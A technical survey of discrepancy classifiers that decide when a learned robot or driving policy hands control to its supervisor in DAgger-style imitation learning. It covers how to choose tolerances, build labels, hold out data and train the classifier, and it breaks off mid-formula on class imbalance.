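# Classifiers that decide when a learned robot policy must hand control to its supervisor

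## What the classifier decides and why robots need it

Imitation learning teaches a robot by example. A supervisor, who may be a person or another program, performs a task while a computer records the robot's sensor readings and the supervisor's responses. A model then learns to map the readings to the actions. Engineers call this mapping a policy, and the robot's learned policy is the learner. The learner rarely matches its supervisor in every situation, so some systems add a second model, called a discrepancy classifier, which predicts from moment to moment whether the learner's proposed action differs from the supervisor's by more than a set tolerance. The supervisor takes over whenever the classifier predicts a difference that large, and the robot acts alone the rest of the time. The first such classifier was part of SafeDAgger, an algorithm for simulated cars that Zhang and Cho introduced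 in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016).

### Copying a driver

A car that steers from camera images makes the need for a supervisor easy to see. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, describe one that they developed at the chip company NVIDIA. Three cameras behind the windscreen filmed the road while people drove, and a computer stored the images with the steering commands of the same instants, about 72 hours of driving in all. A neural network then learned to output a steering command for each image. Training compares the network's command with the driver's and adjusts the network to shrink the average squared difference. If x_1 to x_N are the recorded images, L(x) the learner's command and S(x) the supervisor's, the quantity to minimise is

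(1/N) · Σ ‖L(x_n) − S(x_n)‖²

Plain copying of this sort goes by the name of behaviour cloning.

Bojarski and colleagues trained a network to steer a car, and on a typical drive in New Jersey it steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns. They warn that a network trained only on human driving will let the car drift slowly off the road, because it has never seen how to recover from a mistake. They therefore added views from two side cameras and artificially shifted and rotated images to the training data, and paired each with a steering command that would return the car to its place in the lane in two seconds.

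Covariate shift causes the drift. A competent driver keeps the car near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain very few views from the edge. Any model makes small errors, and one of them puts the car slightly off centre. The camera now shows a view that the training data barely cover, so the next command is likely to be worse, and the car moves further out. Each steering error changes the images the model receives next, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one photograph does not affect the next one.

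Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound, proved earlier by two of them, on how much a learner's errors can add to its total cost. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε in the states that the supervisor visits, and the task lasts T steps with a cost between 0 and 1 at each. The learner's expected total cost can then exceed the supervisor's by as much as T²ε. Roughly, this is because the first error can come at any of T steps and, in the worst case, spoils every later step, of which there may be nearly T. A car that issues five commands a second for twenty seconds takes 100 steps. An error rate of one in a thousand would produce an average of 0.1 errors if errors did not compound, but the bound allows an added cost of 10. Some problems do show this quadratic growth, though driving on a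 wide, straight road, where small slips do little harm, presumably does not.

More recordings of the same kind do not solve the problem. Ross and colleagues trained a steering model on more and more laps by a human expert in Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. The number of falls per lap did not improve. The laps were nearly all alike, and the model learned little from them about getting back from the edge.

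Much newer driving models still have this weakness. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) examines SimLingo, a camera-based model trained on a fixed set of simulated drives. Collisions accounted for roughly 80% of its failed routes on one benchmark, and near-collisions were far more common when the model drove than in its training data. Zhong and colleagues think the collisions probably result from small errors that compound. The numbers are consistent with that explanation but don't rule out other causes.

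### Labelling the states the learner visits

If the learner ends up in places where the supervisor never went, one remedy is to let it go there and ask the supervisor what to do. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) that does this in rounds. The supervisor drives first, and the learner trains on the recording. Then the learner drives, the car wanders off centre as before, and the supervisor supplies the right command for every image along the way. A new learner trains on these pairs and all the earlier ones, then drives in the next round.

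The learner need not have full control while the car collects data. In round i the car follows a mixed policy,

π_i = β_i S + (1 − β_i) L_i

where S is the supervisor's policy and L_i the current learner's. At each step the car executes the supervisor's command with probability β_i and the learner's with probability 1 − β_i. Usually β starts at 1 and falls from round to round, for instance as p^(i−1) for some p below 1; the theory requires only that the average of the β_i tend to zero. In the simplest version β drops to zero straight after the first round. Ross and colleagues report that this often works best, although in a second test, on the game Super Mario Bros., halving β each round did slightly better (an average distance of 3,030 against 2,980, on stages some 4,200 to 4,300 long). On the kart track the simple version needed 15 rounds of about 1,000 images each to produce a policy that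 never fell off.

DAgger also has a better guarantee. The extra cost grows as uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error rate of the best available policy on the states from all the rounds, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the supervisor acts from then on. If the supervisor can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. But u can be as large as T when nobody can undo the wrong action, and the guarantee is then no better than behaviour cloning's.

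DAgger needs many labels because the supervisor must supply an action for every state the learner visits. In Zhang and Cho's racing simulator, plain DAgger gathered up to 390,000 examples a round, from which they drew a sample to train on. Their supervisor was a rule-based program, and a person would tire long before labelling that many. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026), a paper on predicting how traffic moves, still names manual labelling as the limit on DAgger's scale.

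People also label badly under these conditions. When β is zero, the driver's steering has no effect on the car, so the driver gets no feedback. When β is above zero, control switches back and forth between driver and learner. *HG-DAgger* argues that the driver feels this as a lag in the steering and begins to drive differently. The paper suggests that this may explain why DAgger became unstable in the later rounds of its simulated driving test.

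DAgger's other drawback is that a half-trained learner drives the car. The coin toss ignores what the learner proposes, so even a highly unsafe action goes through with probability 1 − β, as Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer point out in *DropoutDAgger* (2017). Kelly and colleagues started β at 0.85 and multiplied it by 0.85 after each of five rounds, so by the fifth round the learner's commands reached the car at about 56% of steps. A higher β protects the car but brings back the original problem, since DAgger with β fixed at 1 is behaviour cloning.

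### Who decides when to switch

Later methods replace the coin toss with a gate, a rule for deciding from the situation who should act. In a human-gated system, a person makes that decision. HG-DAgger, the method of Kelly and colleagues, lets the learner drive until the human expert judges that the car has entered an unsafe region. The expert then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control to the learner. Only the expert's commands during these recoveries are added to the training data. Kelly and colleagues expect these labels to be better because the expert has full control of the car when giving them. In a test on a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions or road departures. The DAgger policy had one of each, and the behaviour cloning policy had one collision and six road departures. Kelly and colleagues caution that the test was too small for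 statistical confidence.

Human gating requires someone to watch the robot constantly and react fast, and Kelly and colleagues rule their method out wherever a person cannot quickly recognise danger. The person watching also has to guess when the learner is ready to take back control. One person can perhaps do this for one car, but Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) argue in *ThriftyDAgger* that it becomes impractical when a few people must supervise many robots.

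In a robot-gated system, software monitors the robot, so the supervisor can do something else until a request for help arrives. The supervisor then has to stop the other task, assess the situation and take control. Supervisor burden depends on how often these requests come and how long each intervention lasts. Because the supervisor is not watching between requests, they cannot catch problems that the software misses.

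*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows how such a gate can err in either direction. Its examples come from a driving simulator and use an older kind of gate, which requests help when several copies of the learner propose widely different actions. When the car in front swerved suddenly to the right, the human expert thought an intervention was necessary, but the gate did not request one. The gate also requested help on a curve that a better-trained learner could already handle. Both moments were hand-picked, so they don't show how often either error occurs.

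### Four outcomes

A discrepancy classifier is a robot-gated trigger that directly predicts whether the learner and supervisor would act differently. It is trained on images with a recorded supervisor command, for which a program can compute the answer. On the road, it must predict without the supervisor's command, because obtaining that command would require the supervisor to work all the time.

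Zhang and Cho argue that a classifier can predict where the learner will err without being able to steer in its place, because predicting errors is the easier task. The classifier does not have to output the right steering angle, only predict whether the learner can handle the situation, and it might do well just by distinguishing crowded roads from empty ones. This is plausible, but it also suggests that the classifier's grounds for an alarm could be coarse.

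The classifier's prediction can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. In the table and in the error rates below, a positive prediction means an alarm.

| | Learner's action within tolerance | Learner's action outside tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| **No alarm, learner acts** | Correct silence (true negative) | Miss (false negative) |
| **Alarm, supervisor takes over** | False alarm (false positive) | Correct alarm (true positive) |

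A false alarm interrupts someone, who must take over a car that was steering acceptably. A miss lets the learner take an action that its supervisor would not have taken, and at that moment nothing distinguishes the miss from a case where the classifier was right not to raise an alarm.

The convention needs stating because papers code the classifier's output in opposite ways. Zhang and Cho's formal definition assigns 1 to states where the learner may drive, but an appendix to the same paper codes safe as 0 and unsafe as 1. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses the name "action discrepancy classifier" and assigns 1 to unsafe states. A "false positive" under Zhang and Cho's formal definition therefore means that the learner keeps control when it should not, while under the LazyDAgger coding it means a needless call to the supervisor. Anyone who compares error rates between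 papers without checking the coding can mistake one kind of error for the other.

### Disagreement, failure and danger

Both *SafeDAgger* and *LazyDAgger* call a state "safe" when the discrepancy is small and "unsafe" when it is large. These labels are convenient but rather misleading, because the classifier predicts disagreement, which is a difference between the robot's and the supervisor's commands at one instant. Failure concerns the whole task, and *ThriftyDAgger* defines it as not reaching any of a set of goal states within the time allowed. Danger is the prospect of physical harm from the present state. *SafeDAgger* in effect measured all three separately in its tests on a simulated car, reporting the error in steering angle, the number of laps completed without leaving the track, and the damage from bumping into other cars.

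Disagreement is often harmless. A robot gripper moving through empty space can take a very different path from the supervisor's and still reach its target, which is why Hoque and colleagues, in the same paper, consider action discrepancy a flawed measure of risk even when the classifier predicts it accurately. A much smaller deviation matters once the gripper is closing on an object. A steering command two degrees off the supervisor's matters little on an empty road but may cause a collision beside a parked lorry. Menda and colleagues note that the deviation a system can safely tolerate shrinks as it nears an unsafe state, so any single tolerance is too strict far from danger or too lax close to it. DAgger's guarantee already separates the frequency of disagreement from its effect, with ε for how often learner and supervisor disagree and u for how much harm one disagreement can do.

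A policy can also fail at its task without causing danger. In the Mario test of Ross and colleagues, the cloned controller often left the character stuck against an obstacle. The expert had always jumped well before reaching one, so the recordings contained no examples of getting unstuck. A car that stops in an empty car park and stays there fails in a similar way.

The most awkward case is when the learner and the supervisor agree on a dangerous plan. Zhong and colleagues took simulated driving states from just before a collision and calculated what would have happened if the car had followed the supervisor's plan. The supervisor was PDM-Lite, a program with access to the positions of all surrounding traffic and a near-perfect record on a standard benchmark. In roughly 30% of those states, its plan still led to a collision. This figure is an estimate because the calculation assumes that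 other road users do not react. One reason for the collisions is that PDM-Lite responds to a predicted collision mainly by braking along its planned path, which is sometimes not enough. A learner that copied PDM-Lite perfectly in such a state would show no discrepancy, and the classifier would be correct not to raise an alarm, since that would only hand the car to a supervisor whose plan also ended in a crash.

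## Choosing how to measure disagreement and how much to tolerate

Training a discrepancy classifier first requires defining the disagreement it will predict. The definition consists of a formula that turns two actions into a single number, and a tolerance value. Every training label depends on both, so a classifier that predicts every label correctly can still be bad at detecting when a robot needs help.

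### The squared distance

Zhang and Cho measure discrepancy with the same squared difference that they use to train the learner. If L(x) is the learner's command for image x and S(x) the supervisor's, the discrepancy is

d(x) = ‖L(x) − S(x)‖²

For an action with several components, such as one torque for each joint of a robot, this means taking the difference in each component, squaring it and adding up the results. The label comes from comparing d(x) with the tolerance τ (tau):

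x is unsafe if d(x) > τ, and safe otherwise

In their racing simulator, steering commands run from −1 to 1 and τ is 0.0025, the square of 0.05, so the learner's command may differ from the supervisor's by up to 0.05, a fortieth of the full range. If the supervisor would steer at 0.10 and the learner proposes 0.13, the squared difference is 0.0009 and the image counts as safe. If the learner proposes 0.17 instead, the squared difference is 0.0049 and the image counts as unsafe.

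Squaring the error discards its direction, so a command that is 0.04 too far towards the ditch gets the same label as one that is 0.04 too far towards the middle of the lane.

Zhang and Cho almost certainly meant their τ of 0.0025 to limit the squared L2 distance, which allows a difference of 0.05. They call their measure an L2 distance, which normally means the distance before squaring, but their formula and the histogram of errors on which they mark τ both use the squared distance. Mistakenly applying τ to the unsquared distance would make the limit twenty times stricter.

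### Fixing a share of the data

Zhang and Cho first trained a learner by behaviour cloning and looked at its squared steering errors on the training examples. They then set τ to 0.0025 so that about 20% of the examples would count as unsafe, and did not base the value on anything about cars or roads. The actual unsafe share was 22.30%.

This rule of thumb is convenient because it requires no knowledge of the robot and gives the classifier plenty of examples of both labels to learn from. But because it fixes the share of the data labeled unsafe, it tolerates more danger from learners that steer worse, even on the same road. If the first learner's steering errors were all half as large, τ would have to drop to a quarter of its value to keep the same share unsafe, and the permitted difference would shrink from 0.05 to 0.025. If the errors were instead four times their original size, the permitted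 difference would grow to 0.2.

What the recordings show also matters. If most of them show an empty, straight road, the errors are probably small and the worst fifth may contain nothing dangerous. If they mainly show sharp bends in heavy traffic, some of the remaining four-fifths could be dangerous.

The rule also doesn't determine how much of the time the supervisor will have to drive. On test tracks, with the learner from the first round of training, the gate gave control to the supervisor 7.11% of the time without traffic and 10.81% with it, well under the 22.30% of training examples that counted as unsafe. The gap could exist because the test tracks were easier or because the classifier missed some of the disagreements.

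Zhang and Cho kept τ fixed after choosing it, and the supervisor's share of the driving fell as training went on. If they had reset τ to catch 20% after every round, the learner would still have been counted as unsafe a fifth of the time, however good it became.

They also note that if τ is larger than the discrepancy in every state, no state counts as unsafe, and their method becomes DAgger with the learner always in control. They say that raising τ gradually towards that point would preserve much of DAgger's theoretical guarantee, though a fixed value worked in their experiments. If τ is zero, any difference counts as unsafe, and a classifier that predicted the labels well would leave nearly all the driving to the supervisor.

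### Which parts of the action count

The learner in the racing simulator also decides whether to brake, but Zhang and Cho left the brake out of the discrepancy d(x). Suppose the car ahead slows down and there is no free lane. The supervisor brakes and steers straight, while the learner steers straight without braking. Their steering commands match, so the discrepancy is zero and the image counts as safe, although the learner is about to hit the car in front.

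Leaving braking out of the labels did no visible harm in their tests, where even the first learner drove without mishap as long as the gate was on. The sample images in their appendix suggest a possible reason. The classifier seems to have reacted mainly to sharp curves and other cars, so it may have raised alarms in traffic anyway. That is a lucky correlation and may not hold on another robot.

Putting the brake back in is complicated because the brake signal is either 0 or 1. With equal weights, any disagreement about braking adds 1, or 400 times τ, to the squared distance, so even a brake pressed one frame late makes the image unsafe. If the brake term has a weight of 0.001, a braking disagreement never makes an image unsafe by itself, but it tightens the limit on steering from 0.05 to about 0.039. For a yes-or-no signal, the weight mostly determines whether a disagreement is always enough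 to make an image unsafe or never enough by itself.

Units cause a similar difficulty. In *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020) control a simulated robot arm through the velocity of its gripper and, in two of their three tasks, a signal to open or close it. If two velocity commands differ by 0.05 metres per second, the squared difference is 0.0025, much smaller than the 1 added by a disagreement about opening the gripper. The same velocities in millimetres per second give a squared difference of 2,500, so the disagreement about the gripper hardly matters.

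The usual cure is to divide each difference by a typical size r_i for that component before squaring, and then to apply a weight w_i:

d(x) = Σ w_i · ((L_i(x) − S_i(x)) / r_i)²

Dividing by r_i removes the units. An engineer might set r_i to the component's full range or to its standard deviation in the supervisor's recordings. These can differ a good deal. A joint that the supervisor hardly ever moves has a small standard deviation, so dividing by it makes tiny differences count for a lot. Even after normalisation, the engineer has to choose the weights by judging which errors matter.

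### Scaling the tolerance to the action range

In LazyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues express the tolerance as a fraction, β_H, of the largest squared discrepancy that the action range allows. One of their test robots, Ant, is a simulated four-legged machine with an eight-dimensional action. If each component runs from −1 to 1, two actions can differ by at most 2 in each component, so the largest squared discrepancy is 8 × 2² = 32. LazyDAgger sets β_H to 0.005, so the tolerance is 0.005 × 32 = 0.16.

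It is less clear whether 0.16 limits the squared distance or the distance itself, because their main text describes the discrepancy as a Euclidean distance. If it limits the squared distance, one component may be off by 0.4 when the other seven match exactly, or all eight may be off by about 0.14 each. If it limits the distance itself, these figures drop to 0.16 and about 0.057. The squared distance makes more sense because 0.16 is a fraction of a squared maximum, but the wording does not settle the matter, and anyone who reuses the number would need to say which they mean.

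Scaling to the range at least makes tolerances from different robots comparable. In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) tried values of τ from 0.2 to 5.0 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with a six-dimensional action. These are 80 to 2,000 times Zhang and Cho's value. The table assumes that every tolerance is a limit on squared distance and that every component runs from −1 to 1.

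| | Components compared | Tolerance | Allowed difference in one component if the rest match | Share of the largest squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Cho, simulated car | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.06% |
| Hoque and colleagues, Ant | 8 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.5% |
| Menda and colleagues, HalfCheetah | 6 | 0.2 to 5.0 | 0.45 to 2.24 | 0.8% to 21% |

The largest possible difference in one component is 2, so at a τ of 5.0 the learner could send one joint the exact opposite of the supervisor's strongest command and still count as safe. Summing squared differences also lets close agreement in most components offset a large error in one. If a single joint could do damage, it would be safer to set a limit for each component.

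### Trying several tolerances

The formula doesn't determine the right tolerance, so researchers have to try some values. Hoque and colleagues started from the 20% rule when tuning LazyDAgger, then ran nine settings to test how sensitive the method is to its two thresholds, β_H and the lower one at which the supervisor hands control back. Supervisor burden jumped at a very low β_H, while the trained robot's reward could fall at high values.

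Both effects are expected. The supervisor is at work most of the time when almost any difference counts as unsafe and seldom steps in when almost none does, in which case the learner presumably gets too few corrections to improve. The useful range is in between, but nine settings are too few to show how wide it is or whether it would be the same for another robot.

Each setting also requires a new training run. With an ordinary classifier, one can compute the scores once and then evaluate any threshold. Here the tolerance changes who controls the robot, and therefore which states it visits and which corrections go into the next round of training, so data collected at one β_H do not show what would have happened at another. In simulation, each new run takes computing time. With a human supervisor, somebody has to supervise the whole training run again for each value, which is a strong reason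 to use a rule of thumb.

### When the supervisor is inconsistent

All of this treats S(x) as a single correct command. LazyDAgger assumes a deterministic supervisor, who always gives the same action in the same state. But a human driver who passes the same bend twice will steer a little differently each time, and no learner can match both commands.

This sets a lower limit on the tolerance. Suppose a driver's steering in a given state is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.025, and the learner has found the average exactly. The learner's command will still differ from the recorded one by more than 0.05 about 5% of the time, or 32% of the time if the standard deviation is 0.05. Two of the driver's own passes through the same bend would differ even more often, because both commands vary. With a standard deviation of 0.025, they would differ by more than 0.05 about 16% of the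 time. The noise also adds up across the components of an action, so an eight-dimensional action with the same variation in each component has eight times the expected squared discrepancy of steering alone.

More training does not remove these labels, and the classifier cannot predict them from the image because they depend on how the driver's hand happened to move. The 20% rule makes this worse as the learner improves, because when its own errors are small, the worst fifth of the examples are mostly moments when the supervisor was erratic.

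The evidence here about human supervisors' inconsistency is indirect. Ablett and colleagues treat human demonstrations as imperfect to a degree that varies from one action to the next, and they blame this for the erratic results of behaviour cloning in their tests, where more data did not always help. They don't measure how much two commands given for the same state differ. Asking a supervisor for the same command twice could show this, but without the feedback of real control, the answers might vary more than the commands the same person gives while controlling the robot.

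A program can be inconsistent as well. The supervisor in Menda and colleagues' HalfCheetah test chooses its actions partly at random. Zhang and Cho's supervisor follows fixed rules, but it has access to the positions of other cars, while the learner has only the image from a front-facing camera. Imagine two moments with identical images. In one, the next lane is free and the supervisor steers at 0.12 to change lanes. In the other, a car outside the camera's view blocks that lane and the supervisor steers at 0. If both moments are equally common, the learner minimises its squared error by steering at 0.06. It is then 0.06 away from the supervisor in both cases, and both count as unsafe however long it trains. Unlike a twitch of the hand, this kind of disagreement may well deserve an alarm, because the learner lacks information that it needs. (Situations in which either command would have been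 fine raise a different problem.)

### A tolerance that depends on the situation

Menda and colleagues tested their objection to a single tolerance using the true discrepancy, which they computed by asking the supervisor at every step. Classifier errors therefore do not affect the results, and any weakness is in the rule itself.

They began with a motor that has to balance an upside-down pendulum. This task has only two state variables, so the states where the learner may act can be drawn on a map. They compared the fixed tolerance with a "doubt" rule, which lets the learner act if ten separately trained copies of it propose nearly the same action. Both rules had to admit the same share of all states. The doubt rule admitted states close to those in the training data. The fixed tolerance admitted states scattered over the map, many of them in dangerous regions where the learner's command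 happened to match the supervisor's. In such a state, the learner's action is acceptable for an instant but may be badly wrong one step later.

On HalfCheetah, when both rules caused the same loss in performance during shared control, the doubt rule trained a better learner than the fixed tolerance. Requiring both low doubt and low discrepancy made the shared system perform better than either rule alone, as expected of a stricter rule, but it improved the learner itself only slightly, and in only one setting.

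Menda and colleagues would have preferred τ to shrink smoothly as doubt grows, and they tried making it inversely proportional to doubt. They settled on two fixed limits because any such function adds more parameters to tune, but they offer no method for choosing those two limits. The approach also assumes that unfamiliar states are the dangerous ones. They concede that this fails at bottlenecks, where the supervisor routinely has to pass close to danger and the recordings contain plenty of examples.

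Ablett and colleagues also object to a single threshold. Their system, FIRE, replaces the distance with a discriminator, a model trained to tell the supervisor's state-action pairs from the learner's. A perfect discriminator would output 0.5 for behaviour like the supervisor's and less for anything else. FIRE stops the robot when the output stays below 0.5 for a set number of steps in a row. This number starts at 20, or two seconds, and FIRE adjusts it based on the user's reactions, adding one step after a needless stop and subtracting three after a failure that the user had to catch. The tolerated difference varies with the state because the discriminator evaluates each action together with the state it was taken in, though the number of steps is the same in every state.

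Waiting for several suspicious steps in a row delays the robot's stop. For their hardest task, which lasts eight seconds, Ablett and colleagues estimate that FIRE needs about 50 such steps, or five seconds, to be right more often than not. Across the three tasks, FIRE predicted failures better than an ensemble's uncertainty in some cases and worse in others. The researchers could not compare FIRE with a discrepancy classifier, because training one requires a supervisor who can answer queries at any time, so the results do not show that FIRE improves on it.

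A more direct answer is to estimate what an action will lead to. Zhang and Cho, in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Simulated Driving*, the 2017 version of their paper, liken their classifier to a value function, which predicts the reward a policy will collect from a given state onwards. The two coincide only if the reward is 1 for acting exactly like the supervisor and 0 otherwise. In ThriftyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues drop that condition and define the reward by the task:

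Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is a learned estimate of the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal if it takes action a in state s and then continues on its own. A gripper in free space should therefore have a low risk score even when it strays from the supervisor's path. A limit on risk permits large deviations in some states and small ones in others, so nobody has to set a separate tolerance for each state.

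Discounting inflates the risk estimate when the goal is far away. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a robot that is certain to succeed in 50 steps has a Q of about 0.61 and therefore an estimated risk of about 0.39. The method also needs a test for whether the robot has reached its goal, and no such test exists for a car that should just keep driving. Hoque and colleagues trust the estimate only near states that the robot has trained on, and they call the supervisor in unfamiliar states whatever the estimated risk. Someone must also choose the limit on risk. In ThriftyDAgger, the limit again comes from a share, the proportion of time steps at which the user is prepared to step in, so it depends on how much help is available and not on how likely the robot is to fail.

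## Building the labels and training the classifier

With a distance and a tolerance settled, a program can label recorded driving without further work from the supervisor, because the recordings already contain the supervisor's commands. SafeDAgger, the algorithm of Zhang and Cho, relies on this. It runs as follows:

1. The supervisor drives, and a computer records two separate sets of images and commands, D_0 and D_safe.
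2. The learner trains on D_0 by behaviour cloning.
3. A program runs the learner on every image in both sets and compares its command with the recorded one. The label y is 1 if the discrepancy exceeds the tolerance τ, and 0 otherwise.
4. The classifier trains to predict these labels without the supervisor's commands.
5. The car drives with the gate on. The learner steers until the classifier raises an alarm, and the supervisor steers while the alarm lasts. The program keeps only the images that raised an alarm, with the supervisor's commands for them.
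6. The kept images join D_0, and the learner trains again. The program then computes fresh labels and the classifier trains again. Steps 5 and 6 repeat for a few rounds.

A label depends on the learner as well as the road. The same picture of a bend can be labeled 1 for an early learner and 0 for a later one, so the classifier goes out of date as the learner improves. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) names this need for retraining as a limit on how far such gates scale.

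The classifier outputs a number f(x) between 0 and 1 for each image, and training minimises the binary cross-entropy:

−(1/N) · Σ [ y_n · log f(x_n) + (1 − y_n) · log(1 − f(x_n)) ]

Only one of the two terms counts for any image, since y is either 0 or 1. An unsafe image adds 0.11 to the sum if the classifier outputs 0.9, 0.69 if it outputs 0.5, and 2.30 if it outputs 0.1, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most. If many similar images have mixed labels, the output with the lowest loss is the share of them that are unsafe. f(x) therefore estimates the probability of disagreement. According to Hoque and colleagues, SafeDAgger raises an alarm when this estimate reaches 0.5.

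A yes-or-no label doesn't record the size of the error. With τ at 0.0025, squared errors of 0.0026 and 0.26 are both labeled 1, while 0.0024 is labeled 0. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) chose a graded target for a similar problem in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*. They trained a second network to predict the probability that an image classifier gives to the correct answer, and tried binary cross-entropy only as an alternative. On a robot, the equivalent model would predict d(x) itself.

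### Why the classifier needs data of its own

Training reduces a learner's errors on its own training images, so those errors understate the ones it will make on new images. In the extreme case, the learner reproduces every command in D_0 to within the tolerance. Every label is then 0, and the classifier minimizes its loss by never raising an alarm. On a new road, the learner's errors exceed the tolerance, but the classifier still raises no alarm.

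Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, took the most thorough precaution by splitting about 150,000 short sequences of people driving in Switzerland into three equal sets. They trained the learner on the first set and the failure predictor on the second, then tested both on the third. They used separate training sets because the learner's predictions on its own training set were "too optimistic to reflect the real failures".

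Zhang and Cho collected D_safe separately but mentioned that setting aside part of the original recordings would also work. Hoque and colleagues did that for LazyDAgger's simulated walking and running robots. They randomly split 4,000 pairs of states and supervisor actions, giving 2,800 (70%) to the learner and setting aside 1,200 (30%).

In both algorithms, though, the classifier trains on the two sets together, so the misleading labels come back in. Suppose the learner is outside tolerance at 60% of sharp bends it has never seen, but at only 6% of those it trained on. If the classifier cannot tell the two groups apart, a 70/30 mixture teaches it a probability of

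0.7 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.22

which is well under 0.5, so it raises no alarm. Trained on the set-aside images alone, it would output 0.6 and call the supervisor. The mixture also gets worse as training goes on, since each round adds images to the learner's set and none to the set-aside one.

The problem was probably less severe for Zhang and Cho than in this example, because their 20% rule for setting τ guaranteed the classifier some alarms to learn from. Their labels would still understate how often the learner goes wrong on new roads.

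Bicer, Alizadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Sample Efficient Interactive End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, judge their learner on the 2,800 images it first trained on instead of a separate set. A significant fraction of these images still counted as unsafe in the first round, presumably because the learner was still far from memorising them after ten passes through the data. This shortcut would fail with a learner that fits its training data closely.

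The learner cannot train on images set aside for the classifier. An engineer could avoid this loss by splitting the recordings into five parts, training five learners that each skip one part, and labelling each part with the learner that skipped it. But the labels would then describe five slightly different learners instead of the one that will drive.

Holding out whole drives, or whole roads, would be safer than splitting the recordings at random. At 30 images a second and 50 miles per hour, a car moves about 75 centimetres between images, so a random split puts near-duplicates in both the training and held-out sets. The learner's errors on the "unseen" images will then be nearly as low as those on its training images. LazyDAgger's random split of individual pairs risks this problem.

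None of these precautions deals with covariate shift. Zhang and Cho expect the classifier to cope better than the learner with unfamiliar states because it trains on separate data. But the supervisor drove while the computer recorded D_safe, so those images also come from the middle of the lane. They cover disagreements between the learner and the supervisor on the supervisor's route, but almost none of the places where the learner's own mistakes would take the car. When the car first drifts towards the verge, the classifier must extrapolate, as the learner does. Hecker and colleagues' recordings have the same gap, since people drove throughout. Bicer and colleagues added side cameras, as Bojarski and colleagues had done, but they don't test whether the extra views improve the alarms. The gate collects off-course images from the first round of step 5 onwards, but only where the first classifier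 already raises an alarm.

### Reading the learner's features

Zhang and Cho's learner passes each camera image, 160 by 72 pixels, through five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image to produce numbers called features. Further layers turn these features into a steering command and a brake signal. The classifier takes the same features from the fifth convolutional layer and passes them through two hidden layers of its own to a final layer, which gives the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe".

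Sharing layers saves computation because the learner has to compute the features for every image anyway, which is the reason Hecker and colleagues give for sharing all but the top layers of their network. Sharing may hardly reduce the number of weights. In the network that Hoque and colleagues used for smoothing cloth, the shared convolutional layers have about 28,500 weights and the classifier's own layers have 3.34 million. But each shared weight is applied at 400 or more positions in the image, so the shared layers still account for most of the arithmetic.

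The saving in data may matter more. In their simulated cloth test, Hoque and colleagues trained the first classifier on 1,500 images made by altering just 100 originals. A network could hardly learn to interpret pictures of crumpled cloth from so few, but it might learn which of the learner's existing features correlate with disagreement. They froze the shared layers while the classifier trained; otherwise, training it would also have changed the robot's actions.

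The drawback of reusing the learner's features is that the classifier can share the learner's blind spots. The classifier computes f(x) = g(h(x)), where h(x) is the features of image x, so two images with the same features always get the same output. For example, a learner that has driven only among dark cars may have features that barely respond to a white lorry against a bright sky, so it steers as if the road were empty. The classifier uses the same features, so it gets little signal that would trigger an alarm, even though this is where the learner's error is worst. More labels cannot fix this while the features stay frozen.

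How likely this is depends on what the learner was trained to do. Zhang and Cho's learner also had to predict ten facts about the scene, including whether there were lanes to either side and whether there were cars ahead and at what distance. These predictions were not used to drive the car, but making them well required features that contained information about other cars. This may be why the classifier responded to traffic even though its labels did not take braking into account. A learner trained on steering alone might keep much less of this information.

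Features also seem to hold useful information about a robot's failures. *SAFE* (2025) examines a vision-language-action model, a large policy that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. When the model was failing, its features gathered in one region, which the paper calls a "failure zone", even across tasks with different objects and instructions. During successful runs they stayed out of it. This supports giving the classifier the learner's features, although an image taken after something has gone wrong may simply look different, which is less useful for an early warning.

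Corbière and colleagues make the error predictor less dependent on the main network. They first train it on the main network's frozen features, then give it its own copy of the feature layers and train that copy further at a reduced learning rate, without changing the original. A robot built this way would have to process every image twice. The copy could learn to respond to the white lorry, but only if some labelled examples contained one.

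Another approach needs no examples of failure. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) measures how far the current features lie from those of the data used to adapt the model to its task, and combines this distance with a check on whether successive plans agree. The distance could flag an unfamiliar scene for which the classifier has no relevant labels, but only if the features capture what is unfamiliar about it.

### When unsafe examples are rare

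Most recorded driving is easy, so most labels are 0. A classifier that never raises an alarm is right 80% of the time if 20% of the images are unsafe, and 98% of the time if 2% are, so accuracy is a poor measure. Cross-entropy is a better one because it improves when the classifier gives higher outputs to riskier images. But with an alarm threshold of 0.5, the classifier calls the supervisor only when disagreement is more likely than not, and few images may reach that level.

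The usual correction multiplies the loss on unsafe examples by a weight w. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, set w to the ratio of negative to positive steps in their training data. If the true probability of disagreement for some kind of image is p, the best output under the weighted loss is

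f = w·p / (w·p + 1 − p)

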